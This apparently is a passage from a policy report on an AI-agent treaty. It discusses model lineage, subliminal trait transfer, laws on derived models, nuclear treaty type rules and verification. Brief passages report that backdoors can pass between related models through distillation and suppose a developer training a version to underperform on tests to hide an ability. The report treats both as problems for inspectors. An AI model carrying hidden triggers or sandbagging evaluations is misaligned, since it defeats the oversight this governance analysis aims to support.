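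Drafters could bring the threshold down in stages as inspectors gain experience. If Anyone Builds It describes a version in which governments declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. It compares this to the 1963 test ban, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. But staging would give the owners of smaller centres time to hide their chips.

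A better solution is to make the duties depend on size. MIRI's draft does this for training. Runs below 10²² operations need no approval, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are illegal. The sample clause could require a short declaration from anyone who runs 100 connected autonomous nodes and apply the treaty's limits only at 1,000. An insurance company with 150 agents would then only have to fill in a form once a year. The lower threshold would also make violations easier to prove if it applied to each site as well as to the whole network. An inspector who found 150 undeclared agents at one site could establish a violation without showing that they belonged to a group of 5,000.

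## What it means for models to share a lineage

An inspector who had found 1,000 connected autonomous nodes would still have to check whether their models share a lineage, which is the sample clause's last test. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines the simplest case. The root of a family tree is a pretrained model that was not itself made by fine-tuning another model. Every other model in the tree was made by fine-tuning exactly one parent. On this definition, two models share a lineage if they descend from the same root.

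This works only if every model has one parent and no generation is missing from the records. Each condition fails for some of the models in use, and fine-tuning is only one of several ways to make one model from another.

### From exact copies to separate training

An exact copy of a model inherits everything from the original, including faults nobody has found yet. Two copies can still act differently if they receive different instructions, but lawyers would not dispute that they share a lineage.

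Developers also make compressed copies, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. The compressed model keeps most of the original's abilities and probably most of its faults. Its weights are different, however, so a treaty that defined lineage as identical weights would miss it. A lawyer could easily call it a descendant, because the developer calculates it from the original and usually adds nothing new.

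Fine-tuning adds something new, but often very little. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a common method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is a table of original weights, B and A are two narrow tables that training fills in, r is their width (called the rank), and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The fine-tuned model contains its whole parent, so it is plainly a descendant. But its owner can ship the correction as a separate file without any of the parent's weights, so a treaty should define descent for the model that runs, not for the files. Lawyers are more likely to argue about how heavy fine-tuning must be to make a new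 model.

A merged model has more than one parent. Its maker averages the weights of several models, a method that *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) also calls "souping". The merged model inherits something from each parent, and a lawyer could call it a descendant of all of them, though it is hard to predict which of their faults it will have.

Mergers make it harder to say where a family ends. Suppose model X comes from one root, model Z from another, and model Y was made by merging a model from each family. X is related to Y and Y to Z, but X and Z are unrelated. If an operator connects 400 nodes of each, the sample clause doesn't settle whether it has one system of 1,200 nodes or two overlapping groups of 800. The treaty could group all models linked by a chain of relations, which gives 1,200, but then one merger could unite two very large families.

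In distillation, the student model acquires its teacher's abilities only through the teacher's outputs, and it can have a different size and design. The word "lineage" doesn't settle whether the student is descended from the teacher, so the treaty text has to. An operator could argue that it isn't, because people who learn from a textbook are not descended from its author. The other side could reply that the student's abilities came from the teacher, and that this is what matters for the treaty's purpose.

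Two developers can also train models from scratch on the same data with the same method. The models have a common source, but it would be a stretch to call that descent, because neither inherits anything from the other. This can also happen within a single company. If OpenAI had trained from scratch the newer model that took over the work on the fluid equations, the agents before and after the change would have had no common lineage, although they were doing the same job.

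### Whether related models fail alike

The lineage test assumes that related models share faults and hidden traits. This follows almost automatically for exact copies but needs evidence for more distantly related models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It left out correct answers because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Random choices among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time on average. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, random choices would agree about 13% of the time, and the models agreed 42% of the time on average.

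Closely related models agreed much more. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be built on a relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Across the second dataset, sharing a developer company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Architecture is only a rough stand-in for lineage, since a developer can train a known design from scratch.

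But more accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies trained them. In the first dataset, coming from the same company raised agreement by only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than two average ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An undisclosed connection is one possible explanation.

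Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see how such agreement could affect applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Nodes in a network that mixes models can therefore still share the same errors.

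### Traits that pass through numbers

Experiments on "subliminal learning" provide more direct evidence that a common base matters. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
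3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often gives the cat as its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), they found it for only four animals. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

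Their explanation was that a student with the same starting weights as its teacher moves in the teacher's direction when it trains on the teacher's outputs, even if those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly proposes that a teacher's liking for cats slightly shifts which numbers it picks, and that only a student with matching internal structures will connect that shift with cats. Shuffling the numbers destroys this signal.

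Later experiments compared related and unrelated students directly. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen model, instructed to love cats, wrote one million number sequences. A student from the same Qwen model then named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. The researchers ran each setting only once, but smaller repeated runs showed the same gap.

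*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that an ability can pass in the same way. The teacher, a Qwen model with extra training in counting letters, wrote answers to general instructions. In the stronger of two versions, a student from the same model gained 32.5 percentage points at counting letters and reached 59.8% accuracy. A student from another base, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student. The paper also reports that backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, can pass between models. Treaty negotiators would worry most about this kind of trait.

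*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen and another model, OLMo, as each other's teachers with three animals and found no transfer in either direction.

However, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when fine-tuning changed all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one test, students trained under instructions that called them ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of their answers when given those instructions again, but in only 0.9% when given Qwen's standard instructions. A test can therefore miss a hidden trait in a related model if it doesn't use the instructions the model was trained under.

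Models may not need a common base to pass traits to one another. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of models that had not yet had chat training, and found that teacher and student did not need to share any of these for traits to transfer. Transfer sometimes worked better in one direction than in the other. Earlier work had found that traits cross between model families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers.

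In chat models, hidden traits seem much more likely to pass from teacher to student when the two share a base model, but a shared base doesn't strictly determine whether they pass. This is a fairly good reason to treat distillation within a family as descent, since data that look harmless can carry these traits. Between families, the case for treating distillation as descent rests mainly on visible abilities, which tests under a treaty could detect without tracing their origin.

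### How existing laws treat derived models

Legislators have already had to decide when a modified model is still the old one, mostly to settle who is responsible for it.

The most detailed attempt never became law. The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which the governor vetoed, listed four kinds of "covered model derivative":

- an unmodified copy
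- a copy with changes other than fine-tuning
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations
- a copy combined with other software

Fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model, and the company that did the fine-tuning became its developer. The list didn't cover distilled models because they are not copies.

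The third item repeated the condition that the cost exceed $10 million, so on a literal reading, a cheaply fine-tuned copy was neither a derivative nor a new model. The drafters surely meant to include cheap fine-tuning, which is the most common kind. A treaty that copied the bill's wording would give operators an argument for excluding most of their fine-tuned models.

New York's legislators tried to cover distillation in the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for "frontier models", roughly the largest ones. Under the bill as introduced, published by the New York State Senate, a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model was itself a frontier model. The bill defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". That definition would have excluded a student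 model as large as its teacher, and might have excluded one that learned only a single dangerous skill. The Senate's text of the act as passed in 2025 narrowed the rule to distilled models whose computing cost more than $5 million.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but an amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced it before it took effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the new version, which applies from 1 January 2027, no longer covers distillation. The current definition, in a bill on the New York State Senate's website (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies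 to a preceding foundation model".

The same words appear in *California SB 53* (2025). Under both laws, a developer that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later added 2 × 10²⁵ would have a frontier model, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. This aggregation rule stops a developer from staying under the threshold by calling each round of training a new model. It probably doesn't apply to a company that slightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

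Developers must also publish a new report when they release a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. Neither law's definitions explain that phrase, so each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Rival states could hardly accept this in a treaty, since each would decide for itself when its duties began. California plans to review its main definitions every year from 2027, and the reviewers must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

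### The European one-third test

Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

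One of the Commission's own sample models shows how high this line is. The model has 2.5 billion parameters, a term that here means the same as weights, and its developer trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The Commission estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × (2.5 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

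A third of that is 6 × 10²² operations. Further training doesn't change the model's size, so a company would have to train it on more than 4 trillion additional tokens to pass this threshold. A hospital that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of medical records would use about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/4,000 of the threshold, so it would not become a provider.

If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. In the example, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10²² operations, or about 2.2 trillion tokens. Setting a lower threshold for companies that don't know their model's history is sensible because it gives modifiers a reason to keep records.

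The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications add up. A company could train the sample model in five rounds of a trillion additional tokens each, and only the combined total would exceed the threshold. This is the same splitting problem, with rounds of training instead of groups of nodes.

Under the guidelines, when a developer merges models or starts from existing weights, the computing that produced those weights counts towards the total used to judge systemic risk. When a developer distills a teacher model, the computing that trained the teacher doesn't count, but the developer has to include the computing that generated the teacher's outputs if they are not public. Distillation from a very large model can therefore add little to the total, even though the student may gain a lot.

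The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the guidelines are not legally binding and that a company whose modification passes the threshold has to document only that modification. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. Such a threshold may be suitable for deciding when responsibility should pass to another company, but it would be a poor way to decide when a lineage ends. A model with 40% more training than its parent still started from the parent's weights and could have kept the parent's faults, so passing the threshold should add a responsible party without removing the model from its lineage.

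### Unrelated users of one model

Because anyone can download an open-weight model, people who have never heard of one another can run closely related models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. One of the smaller families they show starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. The original has 18 children, of which 13 are quantized copies and five are fine-tuned versions. The other 128 members all descend from two of the fine-tuned versions.

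IBM made the root model of the Granite family, but many outside developers made the later ones. If each of the 147 models had ten unrelated users who each ran one agent, there would be 1,470 agents with a shared lineage. These are modest assumptions, and Granite is far from the largest family. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* used 143 models descended from a single Qwen checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

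The sample clause doesn't cover these users because their agents don't exchange information for a common task. Negotiators might rely on lineage instead because connection is hard to prove, but that would put a school and a bank into one system because they had downloaded the same file. If lineage were defined widely enough to include every model that had learned from another's outputs, nearly all recent language models would be related, because developers train them on web text that includes a great deal of AI writing. The European Commission doesn't count the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, partly because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

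Limiting descent to a few generations would not help much. Laufer and colleagues compared the descriptions that developers attach to their models, such as language, task and licence, and found that two models with the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its child. The comparison covers labels, not behaviour, but it suggests that the number of generations is a weak guide to similarity. Licences also tended to become more permissive in later generations, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. If developers don't reliably pass on a licence, treaty drafters can't assume that they would pass on a duty attached to the first model in a family.

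The study's family links come from developers' own reports, and about a third of the models had no descriptive page. Anyone who wanted to hide a model's origin could leave it out, so the treaty would also need technical tests of descent.

### One operator with unrelated models

The lineage test can also exclude systems that the treaty should cover. An operator could connect 1,500 agents and run 500 on each of three unrelated models. The agents would work on one task and exchange information constantly, but no 1,000 of them would share a lineage, so the sample clause would not apply. Teams like Cursor's planners and workers can already mix models this way.

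Mixing models reduces some of the danger. A backdoor in one of the three would affect 500 agents instead of 1,500. But the agents could still share blind spots, as the studies of correlated errors suggest, and the risks that come from their number would remain. An air defence that can stop 800 drones still couldn't stop all 1,500 in an attack if they ran three kinds of software.

The lineage test was also meant to stop owners from passing off slightly fine-tuned copies as separate models. Owners would gain nothing from doing this if the treaty counted connected autonomous nodes regardless of which models they ran. The test therefore mostly closes a loophole created by requiring nodes to share a model, and it opens another for operators who combine models from different families.

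Lineage is more useful for responding to a known fault. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a widely used model, governments would want to warn everyone who ran one of its descendants, whether or not their systems were connected. Lineage would include thousands of unrelated users, which makes it too broad for a numerical limit but appropriate for a warning. An order to shut the models down would need a narrower rule. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the derivatives they controlled, but not copies that other people controlled.

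## Rules that judge a whole type by one member

A treaty could also use lineage to avoid testing thousands of models separately. If inspectors find in a test that one model can break into well-defended networks, they could assume that its relatives can too. Nuclear treaties handled missiles this way for decades, using type rules that treated every missile of a type as having any ability that one of them had shown in a test.

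### Look-alike launchers in SALT II

In the 1970s, American analysts could find Soviet missile silos in satellite photographs but could not see how many warheads each missile carried. Some missiles carried several warheads that could each hit a different target. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, set a separate ceiling on launchers for these missiles.

Under Article II of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), published by the State Department, one launcher could determine how its whole type counted. If a country had developed and tested a launcher for missiles with several warheads, then "all launchers of that type shall be considered to have been developed and tested" for them, except launchers used for tests and training. Under a similar statement, any missile type that had flown with two or more independently targetable warheads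 counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it had also flown with one. The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had flown both ways, so every missile of those types counted as a multiple-warhead missile, even if it carried only one warhead.

The hardest case was a pair of missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*, sent to Secretary of State Kissinger in 1976, reported that the fields had 180 launchers, all of the type that Americans associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some of them held the SS-11, which did not have independently targetable warheads, but there was no hard evidence on the mix. Soviet negotiators had just agreed to count all other launchers of this type towards a limit of 1,320. They wanted special treatment for the two fields, saying that most of the launchers there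 held the SS-11.

A common understanding attached to SALT II names the two areas and includes every launcher there in the total. If the Soviet statement was true and the mix had not changed by 1979, launchers without a multiple-warhead missile took up at least 91 of the 1,320 places. The Soviet Union accepted this overcount, and the Americans could check compliance from space. To prevent similar disputes, the treaty also required new or substantially rebuilt launchers for the two kinds of missile to look different from the outside.

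Aircraft were exempt from a type rule if they had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's job. New paint would not have been enough, because it doesn't affect what an aircraft can carry. Under SALT II, the Soviet Union would have had six months after the treaty took effect to give 31 tanker aircraft such features. The treaty never entered into force, but the negotiators of the 1991 START treaty, now called START I, built on its method.

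### Warheads assigned to a missile type

START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, which the two sides counted indirectly. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) explains that each side counted the other's launchers, assumed that each one held a missile, and multiplied by the number of warheads attributed to that missile type. Fifty missiles of a ten-warhead type counted as 500 warheads, even if their owner had put only six on each.

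The negotiators listed the number of reentry vehicles for each existing missile type in a database. For new types, Article III of the State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* used the largest number with which the owner had flight-tested a missile of that type. Rehearsed releases were included, so a missile that released six reentry vehicles and performed the manoeuvre for releasing four more counted as having flown with ten.

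An owner could still have tested a large missile with a few warheads and added more later. The negotiators therefore set a minimum for most new types, based on throw-weight. This is the weight of the payload that a missile can deliver over a given distance, including the warheads, the device that releases them and any decoys. The formula was:

minimum warheads = (0.40 × throw-weight) ÷ (weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type), rounded down

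Suppose a missile has a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms, and the lightest reentry vehicle its owner has tested on it weighs 300 kilograms. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 1,600 kilograms, and 1,600 ÷ 300 = 5.33, so the missile counts as having at least five warheads. It would count as having five even if the owner had flown it with only three, but eight if the owner had flown it with eight. A later test with a 150-kilogram reentry vehicle would raise the minimum to ten.

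A White House fact sheet says that these rules were meant to prevent undercounting. An owner might have tried to lower the minimum by testing the missile with light loads, so the treaty attributed at least the throw-weight that the missile could deliver at a set range, 11,000 kilometres for land-based missiles. The State Department's *Throw-Weight Protocol* excluded the first seven flight tests unless one of them had carried more than any later test by over 20% or 250 kilograms, whichever was less. This let engineers experiment in early tests but kept them from concealing a heavy load by flying lighter ones afterward.

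START I also let each side lower the number of warheads attributed to a few existing missile types, by up to 1,250 in all, which was called downloading. Because American officials worried that the Soviet Union could quickly put the warheads back, a side that removed more than two warheads per missile had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. Land-based missiles of the same type but with different attributed numbers could not share a base, so inspectors never had to tell the two versions apart at a single site.

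### When a changed missile became a new type

A type rule needs a boundary between one type and the next. The official American analysis, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that a missile was a new type under START I if it differed from every previously declared type in at least one of these ways:

- the number of stages
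- liquid or solid propellant in any stage
- launch weight, by at least 10%
- length without the front section, by at least 10%
- length of the first stage, by at least 10%
- diameter of the first stage, by at least 5%
- throw-weight, by an increase of at least 21%, if the length of the first stage also changed by at least 5%

The list was meant to make a country do substantial engineering and flight-testing before it could claim a new type. It also prevented an owner from hiding a large change in a series of small ones, because it compared a missile with the declared type rather than the latest version. Five upgrades that each added 4% would increase throw-weight by 21.7% in total and pass the last threshold, if the first stage had also changed enough.

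The boundary between existing and new types mattered because an existing type kept its warhead number in the database, while a new type got a number from its own tests and the 40% rule. In June 1991, Bush warned in *Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev* that countries could evade the treaty if they could easily declare a missile new. A country might alter a missile slightly and then count it with fewer warheads. Gorbachev pointed out the opposite danger in *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush*. If the threshold for a new type was too high, a country could increase an existing missile's throw-weight by almost a third, which might let it carry a third more warheads than the treaty counted. The 40% rule would not apply, because the missile would still be an existing type.

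Throw-weight was settled last because it was closely related to how many warheads a missile could carry but was hard to check from outside. The United States at first refused to include it. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* told negotiators that including it would cause the same ambiguities and compliance concerns as in SALT II, where a change of 5% had been enough. By June 1991, Bush would accept an increase of 30% if the first stage also changed in length by 5%, since the other side could verify a change in length. Gorbachev accepted the length condition but proposed 15% for throw-weight. Bush's letter also suggests that both sides had particular missiles in mind that were already in development.

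On 14 July, Secretary of State James Baker announced that this was the only open question (Los Angeles Times, *Only One Issue Bars Arms Pact, Baker Reports*). Bush and Gorbachev settled it in London three days later. According to an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, they agreed on 21% over lunch. That was somewhat closer to Gorbachev's 15% than to Bush's 30%. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that neither side would disclose the details of the compromise.

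### Counting the warheads on each missile

New START, signed in 2010, abandoned the type rule for missile warheads. Each missile had its own warhead count, which could change during the life of the treaty. This was possible because inspectors could check the counts at random. Up to ten times a year, they could visit a base, receive a list of the warheads on every missile there, and choose one missile (or three bombers) to examine. If 10% of a country's missiles carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If only 1% did, the probability would be about 10%. Random checks are therefore good at deterring widespread cheating but would probably miss a few extra warheads.

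The new method also corrected some strange results. The State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010) notes that 96 launch tubes on four converted American submarines still counted as deployed under START I, although the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

Each bomber still counted as a fixed number of warheads. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors would have found none, and the negotiators arbitrarily chose one warhead per bomber. Fifty American bombers with 20 cruise missiles each could carry 1,000 nuclear weapons but would count as only 50 towards the limit of 1,550. START I would have counted them as 500, still half of what they could carry. Both figures were political bargains, and they show that a type rule can undercount as well as overcount, depending on who negotiates the number.

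The Congressional Research Service attributes the simpler rules of New START partly to better relations, which made the two governments less worried about evasion. Relations later worsened. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Washington did not take up President Putin's offer to keep the limits for a time, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*. In November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that it set no timetable.

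### A type rule for model families

In this report's own analysis, drafters could apply the same method to AI models. Inspectors would test some members of a model family and give every member the highest score achieved. Suppose they test five fine-tuned versions of one model on breaking into networks, and the versions succeed in 20, 31, 35, 40 and 62 of 100 attempts. Every model in the family would be rated 62. If the treaty's limit of 1,000 nodes applied only to models rated 50 or higher, an operator would have to count even the nodes that ran the weakest version.

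A type rule would make better use of lineage than the sample clause, which an operator can escape by mixing models from different families. Lineage would only determine each node's rating, so an operator with 500 nodes on each of three unrelated models would reach the threshold of 1,000 if two of the three families were rated 50 or higher.

The rule works best for exact copies. Two copies of a weights file are identical, unlike two missiles from one factory, which always differ slightly. Testing one copy is therefore as good as testing both if they have the same tools and instructions. A compressed copy may perform slightly worse than the original, so the original's rating may slightly overstate its ability.

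For fine-tuned models, the argument depends on what an operator could do next. A silo at Derazhnya that held an SS-11 could later have held an SS-19. Similarly, an operator whose model refuses to write attack software can often remove the refusal with some further fine-tuning, or switch to a more dangerous model from the same family in minutes. Models that differ only by fine-tuning are about the same size, so a machine that can run one can usually run the others. SALT II would have counted in full a missile that carried one warhead but had flown with ten, and there is a good case for treating the model that refuses the same way.

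A type rule would also make it harder to hide an ability. If a developer trained one version to do badly on tests, inspectors could find the ability in another version and apply the result to the whole family.

### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

Missile types changed slowly. START I listed every existing type, six American and twelve Soviet, in a single article. A country could flight-test a new missile up to 20 times as a prototype before it counted towards the main limits. By contrast, Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on one website, and people add new fine-tuned models every day, any of which could score highest in its family.

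That might happen less often than it sounds. If each new version's score were a random draw from the same distribution, the record would change between six and seven times on average over the first 1,000 models, and fewer than five times over the next 99,000. Operators could probably cope with this. But developers improve their methods, and a new fine-tuning technique could raise the best scores in many families within days. An operator's 5,000 uncounted nodes might all start to count overnight.

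The highest score also tends to be too high, because test results vary by chance. Suppose 100 versions all have a true score of 50, and the testing error has a standard deviation of five points. The best of the 100 results would be between 62 and 63 on average, so inspectors would rate every version well above its real ability. They could correct most of this error by retesting the highest scorer before changing the family's rating.

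A bigger problem is that models of the same type can have different owners. When a country tested a missile under START I, the result changed only that country's count. With open-weight models, a student in one country could fine-tune a model at home and raise the rating of a bank's model in another. A government could do this deliberately by training a dangerous version of a rival's most popular model and publishing the score. The treaty could reduce this risk by applying a result to other operators only if they can get the weights or the method that produced it, because their models then have the potential that the rating describes. Otherwise, the rating should apply only to the operator that has the dangerous version.

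AI tests are also hard to detect. Countries could observe each other's missile flights, and Bush considered access to flight data indispensable for verification. But a developer can test a model privately on its own computers, so a treaty would need ratings from inspectors' tests. Even then, a low score might only mean that the inspectors had not found the right instructions to give the model.

The 40% rule suggests a partial solution, because it counted warheads that a missile could carry even if nobody had tested it with that many. An AI treaty could set a minimum rating based on the computing used to train the root of a family, such as the typical score of tested models that used a similar amount. A developer could not then avoid the limit with a huge model that did suspiciously badly on tests. But the relation between computing and ability is much less stable than that between payload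 and warheads, and better algorithms would make the minimum too low unless inspectors kept updating it.

The rule would also count many harmless models. A hospital's version for medical records would get the same rating as a version trained to attack networks. SALT II's exception for visibly different aircraft would be hard to apply here, because more fine-tuning could give the hospital's model the ability to attack networks. START I's requirement to destroy the old warhead platform would be hard to apply too, because deleting one copy of a weights file does not show that the owner has no others. The hospital could more plausibly claim an exemption if its model ran on a machine with no connection to outside networks, because that isolation limits what the model can do and inspectors can check for it.

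### What would make a model a new type

Operators would want to leave a highly rated family, so the boundary between families would matter as much as the boundary between missile types did in 1991. Under Bush's principle, a new type had to be "genuinely new and verifiably different" from existing ones. A model trained from scratch would be genuinely new, and training records might show that it was verifiably different. A heavily fine-tuned model would not be genuinely new, even if it passed the European one-third threshold.

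If drafters still allowed heavy fine-tuning to start a new family, they should copy START I's method of comparing a missile with the declared type. Comparing each version with the root of the family would count the changes from five rounds of training together, just as START I's method would have counted five small increases in throw-weight.

Distilled models are harder to classify. START I had a useful procedure for missiles with a fundamentally new kind of front section. Each side could have at most two such types, and a joint commission had to decide whether the 40% rule applied to them. Until the commission decided, the provisional count was the largest number of reentry vehicles tested. An AI treaty could likewise give a distilled model its teacher's rating provisionally and replace that rating once inspectors had tested the model. Many distilled models are much weaker than their teachers,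 so developers would have a reason to submit them for testing.

The treaty could deal with the speed of fine-tuning by changing ratings only on set dates, such as once every three months, and giving operators some time to adjust. Exact copies would receive the family's rating immediately. But someone could discover a dangerous ability the day after an update, so the treaty would need a faster procedure for emergencies. The temporary 30-day power in MIRI's draft could serve as a template.

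## Checking the count and the lineage

A limit on nodes and a rating for each model family only work if inspectors can find out how many nodes an operator runs and which models those nodes use. Lineage is easier to check than node count, because existing tests detect most kinds of descent with few errors, while the number of agent sessions appears mainly in the operator's own records.

### Counting nodes

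Suppose a company declares 900 agent sessions, which is under the sample clause's threshold of 1,000. At 64 sessions per server, it needs 15 servers. Inspectors find 40, enough for 2,560 sessions. They now know the company could exceed the threshold, but not whether it has. To determine that, they need a record of what the servers did and some reason to believe the record is accurate.

Inspectors would start from the company's declaration and compare it with other evidence. A chip registry, which follows each chip from the factory onward, would show whether the company has chips it did not declare. A site visit confirms what is in the building, and records of use show what the chips were doing. Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to working, including these:

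| Measure | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours per customer and the network between the chips | Usable now |
| Site inspection | Number and type of chips at a known site | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Which chips exist and who should have them | Near-term |
| Location check | Whether a chip is in the declared region | Near-term |
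| Meter on the chip | Number of operations the chip performs | Needs research |
| Sealed processing on the chip | Which program ran | Needs research |

"Near-term" here means that engineers could build the measure without new science. In a location check, for example, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for under $1 million over several years. A tamper-resistant meter would take much longer. Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and enough of the new chips would come into use only after another four years.

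None of these measures counts sessions. Even a perfect meter would only count operations, and the same number of operations could run a few agents on a large model or many agents on a small one. Inspectors would have to get the number of sessions from the operator's software logs, which they could compare with power and billing data. If a company declared 900 sessions, enough to occupy 15 servers, while all 40 of its servers ran at full load, it would have to explain the difference. But it might truthfully say that the other 25 servers were doing other work.

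The tests of autonomy and connection also need logs that record instructions. Billing data can show that machines exchanged a lot of information, but not that they shared a task or that a human approved each step. Sealed processing would make the logs more trustworthy, because the chip could certify which program had produced them.

The 2025 Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly rates rules on computing in data centres as unverifiable if states adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a computing centre that both sides had checked and trusted. These ratings already assume that developers can train large models across many small sites and that algorithms improve quickly, both of which would make verification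 harder.

Verification looks harder for drones. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" now and say it would still be "limited" after five years of work. Inspectors would have to examine a drone's software to tell whether it is autonomous and can coordinate with others, and an army that allowed this might also reveal how to defeat its drones.

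### Comparing weights

Checking lineage doesn't depend on the operator's records in the same way, because the evidence is in the model. Developers begin training by filling a network with random numbers, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that traces of that starting point survive. Each layer contains thousands of small units, and chance determines which unit ends up in which position. The researchers pair every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, most units match the unit in the same position, whereas if the two models started separately, the matches fall in random positions.

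The researchers then calculate a p-value, the probability that two independent models would match in such good order by chance. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values, some too small for a computer to store in the usual format. The test did not link two models that the researchers had trained on the same data from different random starts, so it can distinguish common descent from common training data.

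The result holds after heavy fine-tuning. Llemma, one of the 21 models, descends from Llama 2 through 750 billion tokens of further training, 37.5% of the amount used for Llama 2. That much training would exceed the European one-third threshold, but an inspector could still prove where the model came from.

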